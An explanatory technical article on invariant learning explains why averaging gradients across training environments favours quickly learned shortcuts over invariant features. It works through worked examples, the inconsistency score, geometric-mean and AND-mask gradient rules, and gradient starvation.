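# Convergence speed versus invariance when gradients are averaged across training environments

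## What is an environment, and what does it mean to pool gradients?

Machine-learning models are often trained on data from several sources, such as X-rays from different hospitals, photographs from different cameras, or text from different websites. Standard training mixes these sources and adjusts the model in whatever direction lowers its average error. The error falls quickly, but the model can also pick up patterns that hold in some sources and fail in others. Invariant learning is the study of training methods for finding patterns that hold in every source. These methods usually train more slowly or are less accurate on the training data.

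### Loss, gradient and step size

A model here is a function $f$ with many adjustable numbers, called parameters and written $\theta$. Given an input $x$, such as a photograph, it returns a prediction $f(x;\theta)$, and a loss function $\ell$ measures how far that prediction is from the correct label $y$. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, that measure how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. Gradient descent repeatedly computes these slopes and moves each parameter a small distance against its slope, scaled by the step size $\eta$. Training is slow if $\eta$ is too small and overshoots the minimum if it is too large.

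An environment is a part of the training data collected under one set of conditions. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) let almost anything define an environment, including a location, a period, a measuring instrument or an experimental treatment. Some method names use "domain" for the same thing. Practitioners often know which environment each example came from but discard that information. The makers of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, started with samples from different writers under different conditions, then shuffled them so that the training and test sets had similar mixes of writers. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that shuffling makes the two sets more alike but destroys the evidence about what stays stable from one writer to another.

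Suppose there are $E$ environments and environment $e$ holds $n_e$ examples. The loss of one environment is the average over its own examples:

$$L_e(\theta)=\frac{1}{n_e}\sum_{i=1}^{n_e}\ell\big(f(x_i^e;\theta),\,y_i^e\big)$$

Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Explanations That Are Hard to Vary*, define the pooled loss as the average of these losses. Since the slope of an average is the average of the slopes, the gradient of the pooled loss is the average gradient:

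$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}L_e(\theta),\qquad \nabla L(\theta)=\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\nabla L_e(\theta)$$

Each training step then follows that average:

$$\theta^{k+1}=\theta^{k}-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta^{k})$$

Plain averaging of gradients across environments is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Many programs instead merge all the examples into one dataset, which is equivalent when every environment has the same number of examples.

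The average gradient doesn't show whether a step will lower the loss in every environment, even when the model has only one parameter. If the loss has a slope of 1 in each of two environments, the average is 1. If the slopes are 3 and −1, the average is also 1, so gradient descent takes the same step, but this time it raises the loss in the second environment.

### Cows, camels and the out-of-distribution test

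Arjovsky and colleagues explain the danger with a thought experiment. A model is trained on photographs of cows, mostly on green pasture, and camels, mostly on sand. It fails on easy pictures of cows on a beach because it has learned to label green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel". The training photographs can be divided by country, with 80% of the cows on grass in the first country and 90% in the second. If camels stand on sand at the same rates, and the two countries' sets are equally large and balanced between cows and camels, the colour of the ground agrees with the label on a share $p$ = 85% of the pooled examples.

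The animal's shape is an invariant feature, which means that the probability of the label given the feature, $P_e(y\mid \text{feature})$, is the same in every environment $e$. The colour of the ground is a shortcut, also called a spurious feature. It predicts the label in training, but its relation to the label changes between environments. An animal on green ground is labelled "cow" with probability 0.8 in the first country and 0.9 in the second, and the probability could be 0.1 in a third country where cattle graze on dunes.

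A large network can reach zero training error without using the animal's shape, by following a rule that is right 85% of the time and memorising the exceptions. Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, hypothesises that models driven to low training error find a simple pattern that covers the majority of examples and store the labels of the minority that contradict it. Such a model would get every training example right but misclassify the next cow at the seaside, so a perfect training score is no evidence that a model has learned the shape.

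An ordinary test does not settle this either, because its new examples come from the same mixture as the training data, and the cows are still on grass. An out-of-distribution test uses data from an environment not seen in training. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, show the difference with a small network that tells stars from moons. In their training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images of the same kind, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers broke the link between position and shape, because it had learned where the objects were. Shape and position worked equally well on the training images, and a count of white pixels would have worked too, since the moons were smaller.

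The example of the cow on the beach comes from real photographs that Beery, Van Horn and Perona gave to a commercial image recogniser in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018). It labelled a cow in a pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but its top five labels for a cow on a beach included water, beach and seashore, and not cow. They then measured the effect with camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by an animal's warmth or movement. Because the cameras don't move, each location is an environment with its own unchanging background. A classifier trained on images from ten locations in the American Southwest mislabelled 19.06% of new images from those locations and 41.04% of images from nine other locations in the same region, with the same species.

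The scenery does not account for all of that. When Beery and colleagues cropped the images to the animal, the errors fell to 8.14% and 19.56%, a proportionally larger gap. Lighting, camera type and viewing angle presumably also differ from place to place. The overall mix of species was similar in the two groups of locations, so a change in the mix probably does not explain the gap. *WildIng* (2026) still uses these photographs, alongside pictures from the Serengeti, to study recognition across regions. The cow on grass remains the stock example of a shortcut, for instance in *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of tests for models that handle images and text.

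Shortcuts also occur in text, where *UNMASK* (2026) looks for surface patterns in wording or structure that recur across examples without being logically necessary for the classification. The environments for text can be different sources. Lopez-Paz imagines a training corpus that repeats "The capital of France is Berlin" many times. A model trained on that corpus would give the sentence a high probability, but newspapers, encyclopedias and teachers all contradict it, so a reader who compares the sources can tell that it is false.

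### Two second-hand chess books

In the cow example, the same shortcut is present in every environment at different strengths. Environments can also have separate shortcuts, which Parascandolo and colleagues illustrate with two second-hand books of chess puzzles. One has red arrows showing the correct moves, and the other has solutions handwritten by a previous owner. A student can work through both books by following the arrows in the first and reading the notes in the second, or by learning to play chess.

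Both strategies solve every puzzle in the two books, including those the student has not yet reached, so both have a pooled loss of zero. In a third book with clean pages, only a student who has learned chess makes any progress. We can tell the strategies apart before the third book arrives if we keep the first two separate. A student who had only the book with the arrows would never have learned to read the notes, and one who had only the book with the notes would never have learned to follow the arrows, but either book could have taught chess. Parascandolo and colleagues call the solution that relies on arrows and notes a "patchwork" because it combines a different trick for each environment.

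*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a real case, in which a network was trained on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one, was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions and 0.815 on X-rays from a third, in Indiana. Chance is 0.5. The shortcut was the hospital. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, against 1.2% at the NIH, so sorting patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. Networks could recognise the hospital from the image more than 99.9% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues mention one possible clue, a hospital-specific metal token visible on the scan.

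Such a token contains no information about who is ill within a single hospital, and becomes useful only when data from different hospitals are pooled. When tested on each institution separately, the jointly trained network scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, almost the same as networks trained on one institution alone (0.802 and 0.750). Most of the apparent gain from pooling therefore came from the network's ability to tell the two institutions apart.

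The comparison with Indiana is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Indiana data included only 39 cases of pneumonia and the joint network still scored higher there than either single-hospital network. A controlled experiment by Zech and colleagues is more convincing. They drew 10,000 patients from each institution and varied only the pneumonia rate at each. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as on data from the two training institutions. When the rates were 9% at one institution and 1% at the other, the network's score improved on data from those institutions but not in Indiana.

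Collecting data from similar hospitals may not help much. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, detectors lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospital systems, and models trained on data from a single region also did badly on outside images.

### Why an invariant pattern should survive

All this assumes that a pattern which held in every training environment will go on holding in a new one. The best argument for it is causal. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, consider a target $Y$ and a set of possible predictors $X$, some of which, the subset $S^*$, are the direct causes of $Y$. They assume that in every environment

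$$Y^e=g\big(X^e_{S^*},\,\varepsilon^e\big),$$

where the function $g$ is always the same, and the noise $\varepsilon^e$ always has the same distribution and is independent of the causes. The predictors themselves may change in any way at all. So the mechanism that produces $Y$ stays fixed while conditions around it vary, and the distribution of $Y$ given its direct causes is the same everywhere. The one thing a change of environment must not do is interfere with $Y$ directly. Variables that are effects of $Y$, or merely occur alongside it, come with no such guarantee.

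A small example from Arjovsky and colleagues puts numbers on this. Let $X_1$ cause $Y$ and let $Y$ cause $X_2$:

$$X_1\sim N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad Y=X_1+N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad X_2=Y+N(0,1)$$

The variance $\sigma^2$ is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. Predicting $Y$ from $X_1$ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both. Predicting $Y$ from $X_2$ alone gives $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\tfrac12)$, which is 0.952 in the first and 0.976 in the second. The shortcut is $X_2$, the effect of $Y$, and its coefficient differs slightly between the two environments.

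Now pool the two environments in equal parts and fit $\hat Y=aX_1+bX_2$. The mean squared error is

$$15\,(1-a-b)^2+15\,(1-b)^2+b^2,$$

where 15 is the average of the two variances. The minimum lies at $a=1/16$ and $b=15/16$, with an error of about 0.94. The invariant rule, $\hat Y=X_1$, has an error of 15. Pooled training therefore puts nearly all its weight on the shortcut, and on the training data it is right to do so. Then let a new environment hold $X_2$ at one million whatever $Y$ does. The pooled rule is now off by roughly 940,000, and the invariant rule works as before. (Strictly, the example breaks the assumption of Peters and colleagues, since the noise in $Y$ changes between environments. Arjovsky and colleagues ask for less: the expected value of $Y$ given its causes must stay the same, and the noise must stay within bounds.)

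For the argument to work, the training environments must share the mechanism but differ in the shortcut. Peters and colleagues prove that their method identifies no causes from a single environment, because nothing in it varies. Splitting one dataset into two random halves does not help. If 85% of the cows stood on grass in both countries, comparing the countries would not reveal that grass was a shortcut, and any method that relied on splitting up the training images would fail on the stars and moons. Splitting the data more aggressively can make the mechanism differ between environments. For example, treatment is a consequence of the diagnosis, so grouping patients by whether a doctor later prescribed antibiotics would make the relation between lungs and label vary from group to group. Lopez-Paz, following Federica Russo, accepts that there is no "golden recipe" for choosing environments.

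The theory also does not carry over directly to photographs. Peters and colleagues work with named variables, such as the activity of individual genes, and Arjovsky and colleagues concede that a causal graph is awkward to assume for pixels. For images, the causal argument is a good reason to look for invariance, but it does not prove that a network will find it.

Peters and colleagues had already seen that merging environments puts more data behind each estimate but leaves fewer distinct conditions to compare, so fewer causes can be identified. Parascandolo and colleagues make the same criticism of how neural networks are trained, writing that "GD with average gradients greedily maximizes for learning speed", where GD stands for gradient descent. In the regression above, requiring the invariant rule raised the training error sixteenfold. How much speed and accuracy would a neural network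 lose if it were also required to learn an invariant rule?

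## Why does averaging gradients favour speed over agreement?

Averaging favours speed because each step of gradient descent gives the largest fall in the pooled loss that can be guaranteed from the average gradient, and that average doesn't show how far the environments agree.

### The step that gradient descent takes

The slope of the loss can change as soon as the parameters move, so to decide how far to move, we need a limit on how quickly it changes. Suppose there is a constant $K$ such that moving the parameters by some distance never changes the gradient by more than $K$ times that distance. The lecture note *Machine Learning* (2025) proves what follows from this, a result known as the descent lemma:

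$$L(\theta')\le L(\theta)+\nabla L(\theta)^\top(\theta'-\theta)+\frac{K}{2}\|\theta'-\theta\|^2$$

The right-hand side, as a function of the new parameters $\theta'$, is a bowl. It touches the pooled loss at the current point $\theta$ and never lies below it anywhere else. The true loss may have a complicated shape, but the bottom of the bowl is easy to find. Setting its slope to zero gives $\nabla L(\theta)+K(\theta'-\theta)=0$, and so

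$$\theta'=\theta-\frac{1}{K}\nabla L(\theta).$$

This is a gradient descent step with $\eta=1/K$. Putting it back into the bound shows how much the loss must fall, as Balles, Pedregosa and Le Roux (2020), in *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent*, do for a more general family of methods:

$$L(\theta')\le L(\theta)-\frac{1}{2K}\|\nabla L(\theta)\|^2$$

With one parameter, an average slope of 1 and $K=2$, the step has length ½ and the loss falls by at least ¼. The bowl depends on the environments' gradients only through their average, so the previous section's slopes of 1 and 1 lead to the same step as its slopes of 3 and −1.

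### In what sense this is fastest

If we know only the gradient and $K$, no other step guarantees a larger fall in the loss, because the true loss might be the bowl itself. Averaging maximises speed in this sense, but the guarantee covers only a single step and depends on using Euclidean distance.

Steepest descent can be slow over a whole run because it looks only one step ahead. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024), a textbook, calls it a local, "greedy" choice that may not be optimal globally. For example, on a quadratic loss with curvature 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another, gradient descent with $\eta=1$ removes the error in the first direction in one step. It removes only 1% of the remaining error in the second direction at each step, so it needs 459 steps to shrink that error a hundredfold. Newton's method divides the gradient by the curvature and reaches the minimum in one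 step.

A Newton step requires solving a system of equations as large as the number of parameters. In a neural network some curvatures can also be negative, in which case the step may raise the loss. Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, avoided this by using the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation to the Hessian that leaves out the model's own curvature and has no negative curvatures for the usual losses. Training language models of up to 150 million parameters with very large batches, they reached a target loss in 54 steps, compared with 292 for SOAP, a strong existing optimiser. Each of the 54 steps contained a smaller optimisation run, and their implementation was about 1.5 times slower than standard training.

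Changing the measure of distance also changes which step is steepest. Balles and colleagues measure a step by the largest change in any one parameter. Minimising the corresponding bowl gives sign descent, which moves every parameter by the same amount and uses only the sign of its gradient to choose the direction. *Provable Benefit of SignGD* (2025) likewise presents gradient descent and sign descent as one algorithm with two measures of distance. Sign descent matters in practice because it is close to Adam, one of the most widely used optimisers. When Balles and colleagues shuffled Adam's scaling factors among the parameters, or replaced them with their average, small image classifiers trained about as well as before. Their theory favours sign descent when the largest curvature is far above the average and the Hessian is concentrated on its diagonal, so the slope for each parameter depends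 mainly on that parameter. They report that both conditions are common in deep networks.

Plain gradient descent is not the fastest optimiser available. Newton's method and Adam may reach a low pooled loss sooner, but as normally used they also start from the pooled gradient, so they use no more information about whether the environments agree.

### What an average does with disagreement

Backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients in a network, handles each example independently. Parascandolo and colleagues observe that every pattern looks relevant in a dataset with one example. If there is only one chess puzzle, a red arrow next to a move is a good clue. Adding another example only adds another gradient to the sum. Any comparison between examples or environments must therefore happen when the gradients are combined.

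Write $\bar g$ for the average gradient. For a small step, the loss of environment $e$ changes by about $-\eta\,\nabla L_e^\top\bar g$. Four small cases with two environments, A and B, show what this means:

| Gradient in A | Gradient in B | Average | Change in A's loss | Change in B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | −η | −η |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (½, ½) | −η/2 | −η/2 |
| (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
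| (3, 0) | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | −3η | +η |

Parascandolo and colleagues compare averaging to a logical OR, which is true if at least one of its inputs is true. This fits the orthogonal gradients in the second row. Only A changes the first parameter and only B changes the second, and the average keeps both changes at half size. The comparison fails in the third row, where both environments have a strong gradient but the parameter does not move. In the fourth row, the larger gradient decides the direction. Averaging is closer to a vote weighted by the size of each gradient, and it behaves like an OR only when the environments' gradients do not oppose each other.

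The third row also shows that the average gradient can be zero because the environments' gradients cancel, as well as because every environment is at its minimum. If $L_A=\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$ and $L_B=\tfrac12(\theta+1)^2$, pooled training stops at $\theta=0$, where neither environment is at its minimum. Hu, Ho and Yu (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization*, use the standard term "Pareto stationary" for a point where some weighted average of the gradients, with non-negative weights that sum to one, equals zero. This definition also includes points where every environment is at its own minimum.

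*Jacobian Descent for Multi-Objective Optimization* (Quinton and Rey, 2024) defines two vectors as conflicting if their dot product is negative. A small enough step raises the loss of any environment whose gradient conflicts with the update. The plain average can conflict with some of the gradients being averaged, so Quinton and Rey propose UPGrad, a rule whose update never conflicts with any of them. UPGrad adjusts each gradient as little as possible so that it conflicts with none of the others, then averages the adjusted gradients.

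Results with UPGrad are also evidence against a simple trade-off between speed and agreement. Quinton and Rey treated every training image as a separate objective and trained small networks on 1,024 images from each of six datasets, tuning the step size for each rule. On all six, UPGrad lowered the average training loss faster over the whole run than the plain average did, even though the plain average is the greediest rule for that loss at each step. They suggest that easy images may otherwise outweigh hard ones early in training, or that safer updates allow larger steps. They compared the rules by progress through training, and they acknowledge that UPGrad still needs work to reduce its computing overhead.

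Averaging does reward agreement to some extent. With $E$ environments, a gradient component shared by all of them keeps its full size, while a component found in only one shrinks to $1/E$ of its size. Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, uses this effect to explain why networks generalise at all when they are capable of memorising random data: the overall gradient is strongest in directions where the gradients of similar examples reinforce each other. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) turns the idea into a measure of coherence, which for environments would be

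$$\frac{\|\bar g\|^2}{\frac1E\sum_e\|\nabla L_e\|^2}.$$

The score is 1 when all the gradients are identical and 0 when their average is zero. The scores for the table's four rows are 1, 0.5, 0 and 0.2. Averaging is a weak filter for agreement. If a shortcut appears in only one of ten environments, averaging reduces its gradient to a tenth, but the model still learns it faster than an invariant feature if its original gradient was more than ten times as large.

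### Two books and three weights

The two chess books from the previous section make a model small enough to solve by hand. Let the model have a weight $c$ on real chess knowledge, a weight $r$ on the red arrows in book A, and a weight $n$ on the handwritten notes in book B. Suppose the arrows and notes are three times as strong a signal as the chess knowledge, and the correct output is always 1:

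$$L_A=\tfrac12(c+3r-1)^2,\qquad L_B=\tfrac12(c+3n-1)^2$$

With all three weights at zero, the gradient for $(c,r,n)$ is $(-1,-3,0)$ in book A and $(-1,0,-3)$ in book B. The average is $(-1,-1.5,-1.5)$. Averaging halves each shortcut's gradient, but the weights on both shortcuts still grow faster than the weight on chess knowledge.

The first step along the averaged gradient lowers the pooled loss by about $5.5\eta$, whereas a step that changed only $c$, the one weight on which the books agree, would lower it by about $\eta$. With $\eta=0.1$, averaging reduces the prediction error to a hundredth of its initial size in 6 steps, while the rule that changes only $c$ takes 44.

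The faster run ends at $c=2/11$ and $r=n=3/11$. It predicts perfectly in both books, but in a third book with clean pages it outputs 0.18 instead of 1. The slower run ends at $c=1$ with no weight on either shortcut, and it is correct in all three books.

Avoiding conflict would not have helped, because the average conflicts with neither book's gradient. Hu and colleagues prove that a rule reaches Pareto stationarity at the best possible general rate if its update is always a weighted average of the gradients and never conflicts with any of them. But the mixture of arrows and notes has zero loss in both books and is Pareto stationary, so this guarantee of speed covers both the mixture and the solution that uses only chess. To exclude patchworks, a rule has to detect that the arrows matter in only one book.

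### A score for inconsistent solutions

Parascandolo and colleagues try to detect this from the shape of the loss around a finished solution. Their example is a loss function of two parameters with two minima, and the pooled loss is zero at both. Training on either environment alone can lead to the first minimum, but the second, like the mixture of arrows and notes, appears only when the two losses are added together.

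Their inconsistency score measures the difference. Let $\theta^*$ be a solution and choose a small tolerance $\epsilon$. For each environment $e$, let $N_e$ be the set of points that a path from $\theta^*$ can reach without changing that environment's loss by more than $\epsilon$. As far as $e$ is concerned, all these points are about as good as $\theta^*$. The score is the largest gap that another environment's loss can show at any of them:

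$$\mathcal I^{\epsilon}(\theta^*)=\max_{e,\,e'}\ \max_{\theta\in N_e}\big|L_{e'}(\theta)-L_e(\theta^*)\big|$$

*Fishr* (Ramé, Dancette and Cord, 2021) writes the score in this form, which matches the original proof. Parascandolo and colleagues' printed definition instead has $L_e(\theta)$ as the last term, which changes the score by at most $\epsilon$.

A low score means that the solution is "hard to vary", a phrase from the physicist David Deutsch: a change that one environment would tolerate does little harm in the others. Parascandolo and colleagues then define the Invariant Learning Consistency (ILC) of a training algorithm as minus the average score of the solutions it reaches from random starting points $\theta^0$:

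$$\mathrm{ILC}=-\,\mathbb E_{\theta^0}\big[\mathcal I^{\epsilon}(\theta^*)\big]$$

The ILC depends on the model as well as the algorithm, so a different network architecture could raise it without changing how gradients are combined.

Their example of a very inconsistent solution is a network with two hidden neurons, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function $1/(1+e^{-z})$:

$$f(x)=\theta_5\,\sigma(\theta_1x+\theta_2)+\theta_6\,\sigma(\theta_3x+\theta_4)$$

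The target is a staircase that starts at 0, climbs to 1 between $x=0.4$ and $x=0.5$, and climbs to 2 between $x=0.7$ and $x=0.8$. Environment A contains the inputs below 0.5 and environment B contains the rest. The parameters $(100,-50,100,-75,1,1)$ assign one neuron to each step. If the inputs are spread evenly, the mean squared error is about 0.05 in A and under 0.01 in B.

Changing $\theta_6$, the height of the second step, from 1 to −0.5 raises the error in B to about 1.1 but leaves the error in A the same, because the second neuron is practically switched off there. Even $\theta_6=1{,}000{,}000$ would change the output in A by less than 0.0001, so the inconsistency score is enormous.

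But the target is the same function in both environments, and this network fits it in both, so it has not learned anything false. The score is high because only B's data constrain $\theta_6$. A model that correctly learned about a disease seen at only one hospital would also score high.

The model of the two chess books has a related problem. Book A's loss does not depend on $n$, so $n$ can take any value without leaving $N_A$, while book B's loss grows without limit. This is true at both the patchwork solution and the solution that uses only chess, so both have an infinite score. A high score means that a parameter matters in one environment and not in another, which is a reason to suspect that the model relies on a shortcut but doesn't prove it.

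### Arithmetic and geometric means of curvature

The score becomes easy to calculate if the environments share a minimum with zero loss. Near that minimum, each environment's loss is approximately a bowl. Suppose also that the Hessians are diagonal, so that each direction $i$ has its own curvature $h_i^e$ in environment $e$. Parascandolo and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which the Hessians of trained networks were strongly dominated by their diagonals. With distances measured from the minimum,

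$$L_e(\theta)\approx\frac12\sum_i h_i^e\,\theta_i^2.$$

Suppose the curvatures in three directions are (0.05, 1, 0.5) in environment A and (1, 0.05, 0.5) in B. The first direction is nearly flat in A and steep in B, the second is the reverse, and the third is the same in both. If we move in the first direction until A's loss reaches $\epsilon$, then $\theta_1^2=40\epsilon$ and B's loss is $20\epsilon$. No movement that keeps one environment's loss within $\epsilon$ raises the other's above $20\epsilon$, so the score is $20\epsilon$. The derivations in Parascandolo and colleagues and in Ramé and colleagues show that, for diagonal curvatures, the score is $\epsilon$ times the largest ratio between the two environments' curvatures in any direction, which is $\epsilon$ when the curvatures are identical.

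Ramé and colleagues also drop the assumption of zero loss. Any difference between the environments' losses at the solution then adds to the inconsistency score, so an environment with noisier labels can make a solution look inconsistent even if the loss surfaces around it have the same shape.

Averaging the gradients is the same as averaging the curvatures, which gives (0.525, 0.525, 0.5) and hides the conflict in the first two directions. The geometric mean, the square root of the product of the two curvatures, gives (0.224, 0.224, 0.5), so the conflict still shows up as lower values in those directions. Parascandolo and colleagues explain that, loosely speaking, a sum is large if any of its terms is large, while a product is large only if all its factors are. They therefore describe the geometric mean as a logical AND.

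The difference affects the speed of training. In a direction with curvature $h$, each step multiplies the remaining error by $1-\eta h$, so after $k$ steps a fraction $(1-\eta h)^k$ is left. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026), an analysis of objectives for invariant learning, uses the same formula to predict how many steps it takes for a small disturbance to shrink to a tenth. With $\eta=0.9$, these are the numbers of steps needed to shrink the error a hundredfold:

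| Direction | Curvature in A | Curvature in B | Arithmetic mean | Steps | Geometric mean | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.525 | 8 | 0.224 | 21 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.525 | 8 | 0.224 | 21 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8 | 0.5 | 8 |

The geometric mean leaves the third direction alone and makes the other two take more than twice as long.

Parascandolo and colleagues link the two means to the score by an upper bound, which uses the determinants (here, the products of the curvatures) of the two mean Hessians:

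$$\mathcal I^{\epsilon}(\theta^*)\le 2\epsilon\left(\frac{\det H_{\text{arithmetic}}}{\det H_{\text{geometric}}}\right)^2$$

The factor of 2 is too small. If the first direction were the only one, the bound would give $11\epsilon$, below the true value of $20\epsilon$. The steps of the proof actually give a factor of 4, which raises the bound to $22\epsilon$. A large gap between the two means still goes with an inconsistent solution, but the exact ratio is a better guide than the bound.

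A practical version avoids the Hessians by taking the geometric mean of the environments' gradients for each parameter, which has the same effect near a shared minimum. Elsewhere, the geometric mean has no natural value when the gradients have opposite signs, and a single zero gradient stops the parameter from moving, however strongly the other environments' gradients agree.

Adam causes another problem because it rescales each parameter's gradient, which would largely cancel the slowdown in the table, so only the zeros would still have much effect. Parascandolo and colleagues therefore use a simpler rule in their experiments, the AND-mask, which keeps the ordinary average but sets it to zero wherever too few environments agree on the sign.

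### When slowing down changes the solution

In the example with three curvatures, both rules reach the same minimum, but the geometric mean takes longer. After 8 steps, it would leave 17% of the original error in the first two directions, while averaging would leave less than 1%. The environments differ there only in how steep the loss is, and both have their minimum in the same place, so the slower rule has no advantage.

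A slower rule can lead to a different solution when there are several minima. The two chess books have a whole line of minima, since any weights with $c+3r=1$ and $c+3n=1$ fit both books perfectly. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) studies which solution an optimiser reaches in such cases. For squared errors in a linear model like this one, gradient descent ends at the solution closest to its starting point in ordinary distance. If training starts from zero, that solution is the patchwork, because a strong signal needs only a small weight. The geometric mean of the two gradients is zero for $r$ and for $n$ throughout training, so only $c$ changes and the model ends up using chess alone. If training had started at the patchwork solution, every gradient would have been zero and neither rule would have changed the weights.

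Training also normally ends once the loss is low enough, and Parascandolo and colleagues point out that a model that has learned shortcuts by then will not learn the invariant pattern. A rule that suppresses shortcuts gives the model more time to learn the invariant pattern, but whether that is enough depends on which feature the model would have learned first.

All of this requires the environments to disagree about the shortcut, and in the example of cows on grass they hardly do. If a model has a single weight $w$ on the colour of the ground, a squared loss, and colour and label coded as ±1, the two countries' agreement rates of 80% and 90% give gradients of −0.6 and −0.8 at $w=0$. Their arithmetic mean is −0.7 and their geometric mean is about −0.69, so the geometric mean slows the shortcut by only about 1%. Averaging continues to $w=0.7$. The geometric mean still keeps most of the shortcut,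 stopping at $w=0.6$ because the two gradients have opposite signs beyond that point.

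## Why does gradient descent often learn the shortcut first?

Gradient descent often learns a shortcut first because the shortcut is simpler than the invariant feature and so produces a stronger gradient at the start of training. Once the model relies on the shortcut, it gets most training examples right and its loss is low. This leaves only a small gradient for learning the invariant feature.

### How a learned shortcut weakens the gradient

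Most classifiers train on the logistic loss, also called cross-entropy. For one example it is $-\log q$, where $q$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The gradient of this loss weights each example by $1-q$. With two classes, an untrained model has $q=0.5$ everywhere, so every weight is 0.5. Once the model reaches $q=0.99$ on an example, the weight drops to 0.01, whichever feature the model used to get it right.

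*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect "gradient starvation". Its theorem concerns two features that both identify a class perfectly, one present in every example of that class and the other in only some. Suppose every photograph of a cow shows its head, a third also show its horns, and camels have neither feature. The network will not confidently recognise a cow from its horns alone, because it already classifies the horned cows correctly by their heads. Both features are invariant here, so starvation can happen without a shortcut.

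Pezeshki and colleagues give a geometric example in *Gradient Starvation* (2020). They trained a two-layer network with 500 hidden units to separate two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network used both the horizontal and the vertical coordinate. When they shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate.

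Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, calculate how much gradient is left when the shortcut is right on only a share $p$ of the examples. The best a model can do with the shortcut alone is to give probability $p$ to the label that the shortcut indicates. Examples where the shortcut is right then have a weight of $1-p$, and examples where it is wrong have a weight of $p$. The average weight is

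$$p\,(1-p)+(1-p)\,p=2p(1-p).$$

Without a useful shortcut the average weight would still be ½, so the gradient towards the invariant feature shrinks by a factor of

$$\frac{2p(1-p)}{1/2}=4p(1-p).$$

Take 100 photographs, 90 of which fit the shortcut. Their total weight is 50 before training. After the model has learned the shortcut, the 90 have a total weight of 9 and the 10 exceptions also have a total weight of 9. That makes 18, or 0.36 of the original 50. If learning time is inversely proportional to the gradient, the factor implies these delays:

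| Share $p$ on which the shortcut is right | Remaining gradient, $4p(1-p)$ | Learning time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1× |
| 0.6 | 0.96 | 1.04× |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 1.6× |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 2.8× |
| 0.95 | 0.19 | 5.3× |
| 0.99 | 0.04 | 25× |

The two halves of the sum are equal, so the examples that fit the shortcut and those that contradict it push its weight equally hard in opposite directions, and its gradient is zero. Both groups still push the model towards the invariant feature, so the remaining gradient has the same direction as on balanced data but is smaller.

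Qiu and colleagues derive the factor for the point in training when one part of the network has fitted the shortcut perfectly and the rest still outputs almost nothing. In their numerical calculations, the slowdown eases as the model becomes more confident in the invariant feature.

### Which feature starts ahead

The calculation assumes that the model learns the shortcut first. Researchers usually explain this by simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple patterns before complex ones, but they measure simplicity in different ways. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah and colleagues, 2020) measures it by the number of straight segments a boundary needs to separate the classes perfectly. Qiu and colleagues measure it by the amount of computation gradient-based training needs to learn a feature.

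They build their features from inputs that are each +1 or −1. A parity is the product of several such inputs, and the number of inputs in the product is its degree. Parities of high degree are hard to learn because the product is unpredictable until the model has found every input in it. Suppose there are $n$ inputs, the shortcut is a parity of degree $s$, and the invariant feature is a parity of degree $c$ that always equals the label. For some of the neurons at the start of training, the gradients on the two features' inputs exceed those on irrelevant inputs by

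$$\text{shortcut: }\big(p-\tfrac12\big)\,|\xi_{s-1}-\xi_{s+1}|,\qquad \text{invariant feature: }\tfrac12\,|\xi_{c-1}-\xi_{c+1}|.$$

Here $\xi_k$ is the correlation between a majority vote of all $n$ inputs and the product of $k$ of them. Its size falls roughly as $n^{-(k-1)/2}$, so each extra input in the product makes the starting gradient much smaller.

With 21 inputs, a shortcut of degree 2 and an invariant feature of degree 4, the shortcut's initial gradient is $17(2p-1)$ times the invariant feature's, or about 13.6 times at $p=0.9$. If the features have the same degree, the ratio is $2p-1$, or 0.8, and the invariant feature starts with a slightly larger gradient because it is right more often. If the degrees are swapped, the shortcut's initial gradient is only about a twentieth of the invariant feature's.

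To see how learning the shortcut first affects the rest of training, Qiu and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 100 hidden neurons on a continuous stream of new examples. They measured how long its predictions took to reach a correlation of 0.95 with the invariant feature on balanced data. Simpler shortcuts caused longer delays, but even a shortcut almost as complex as the invariant feature slowed training.

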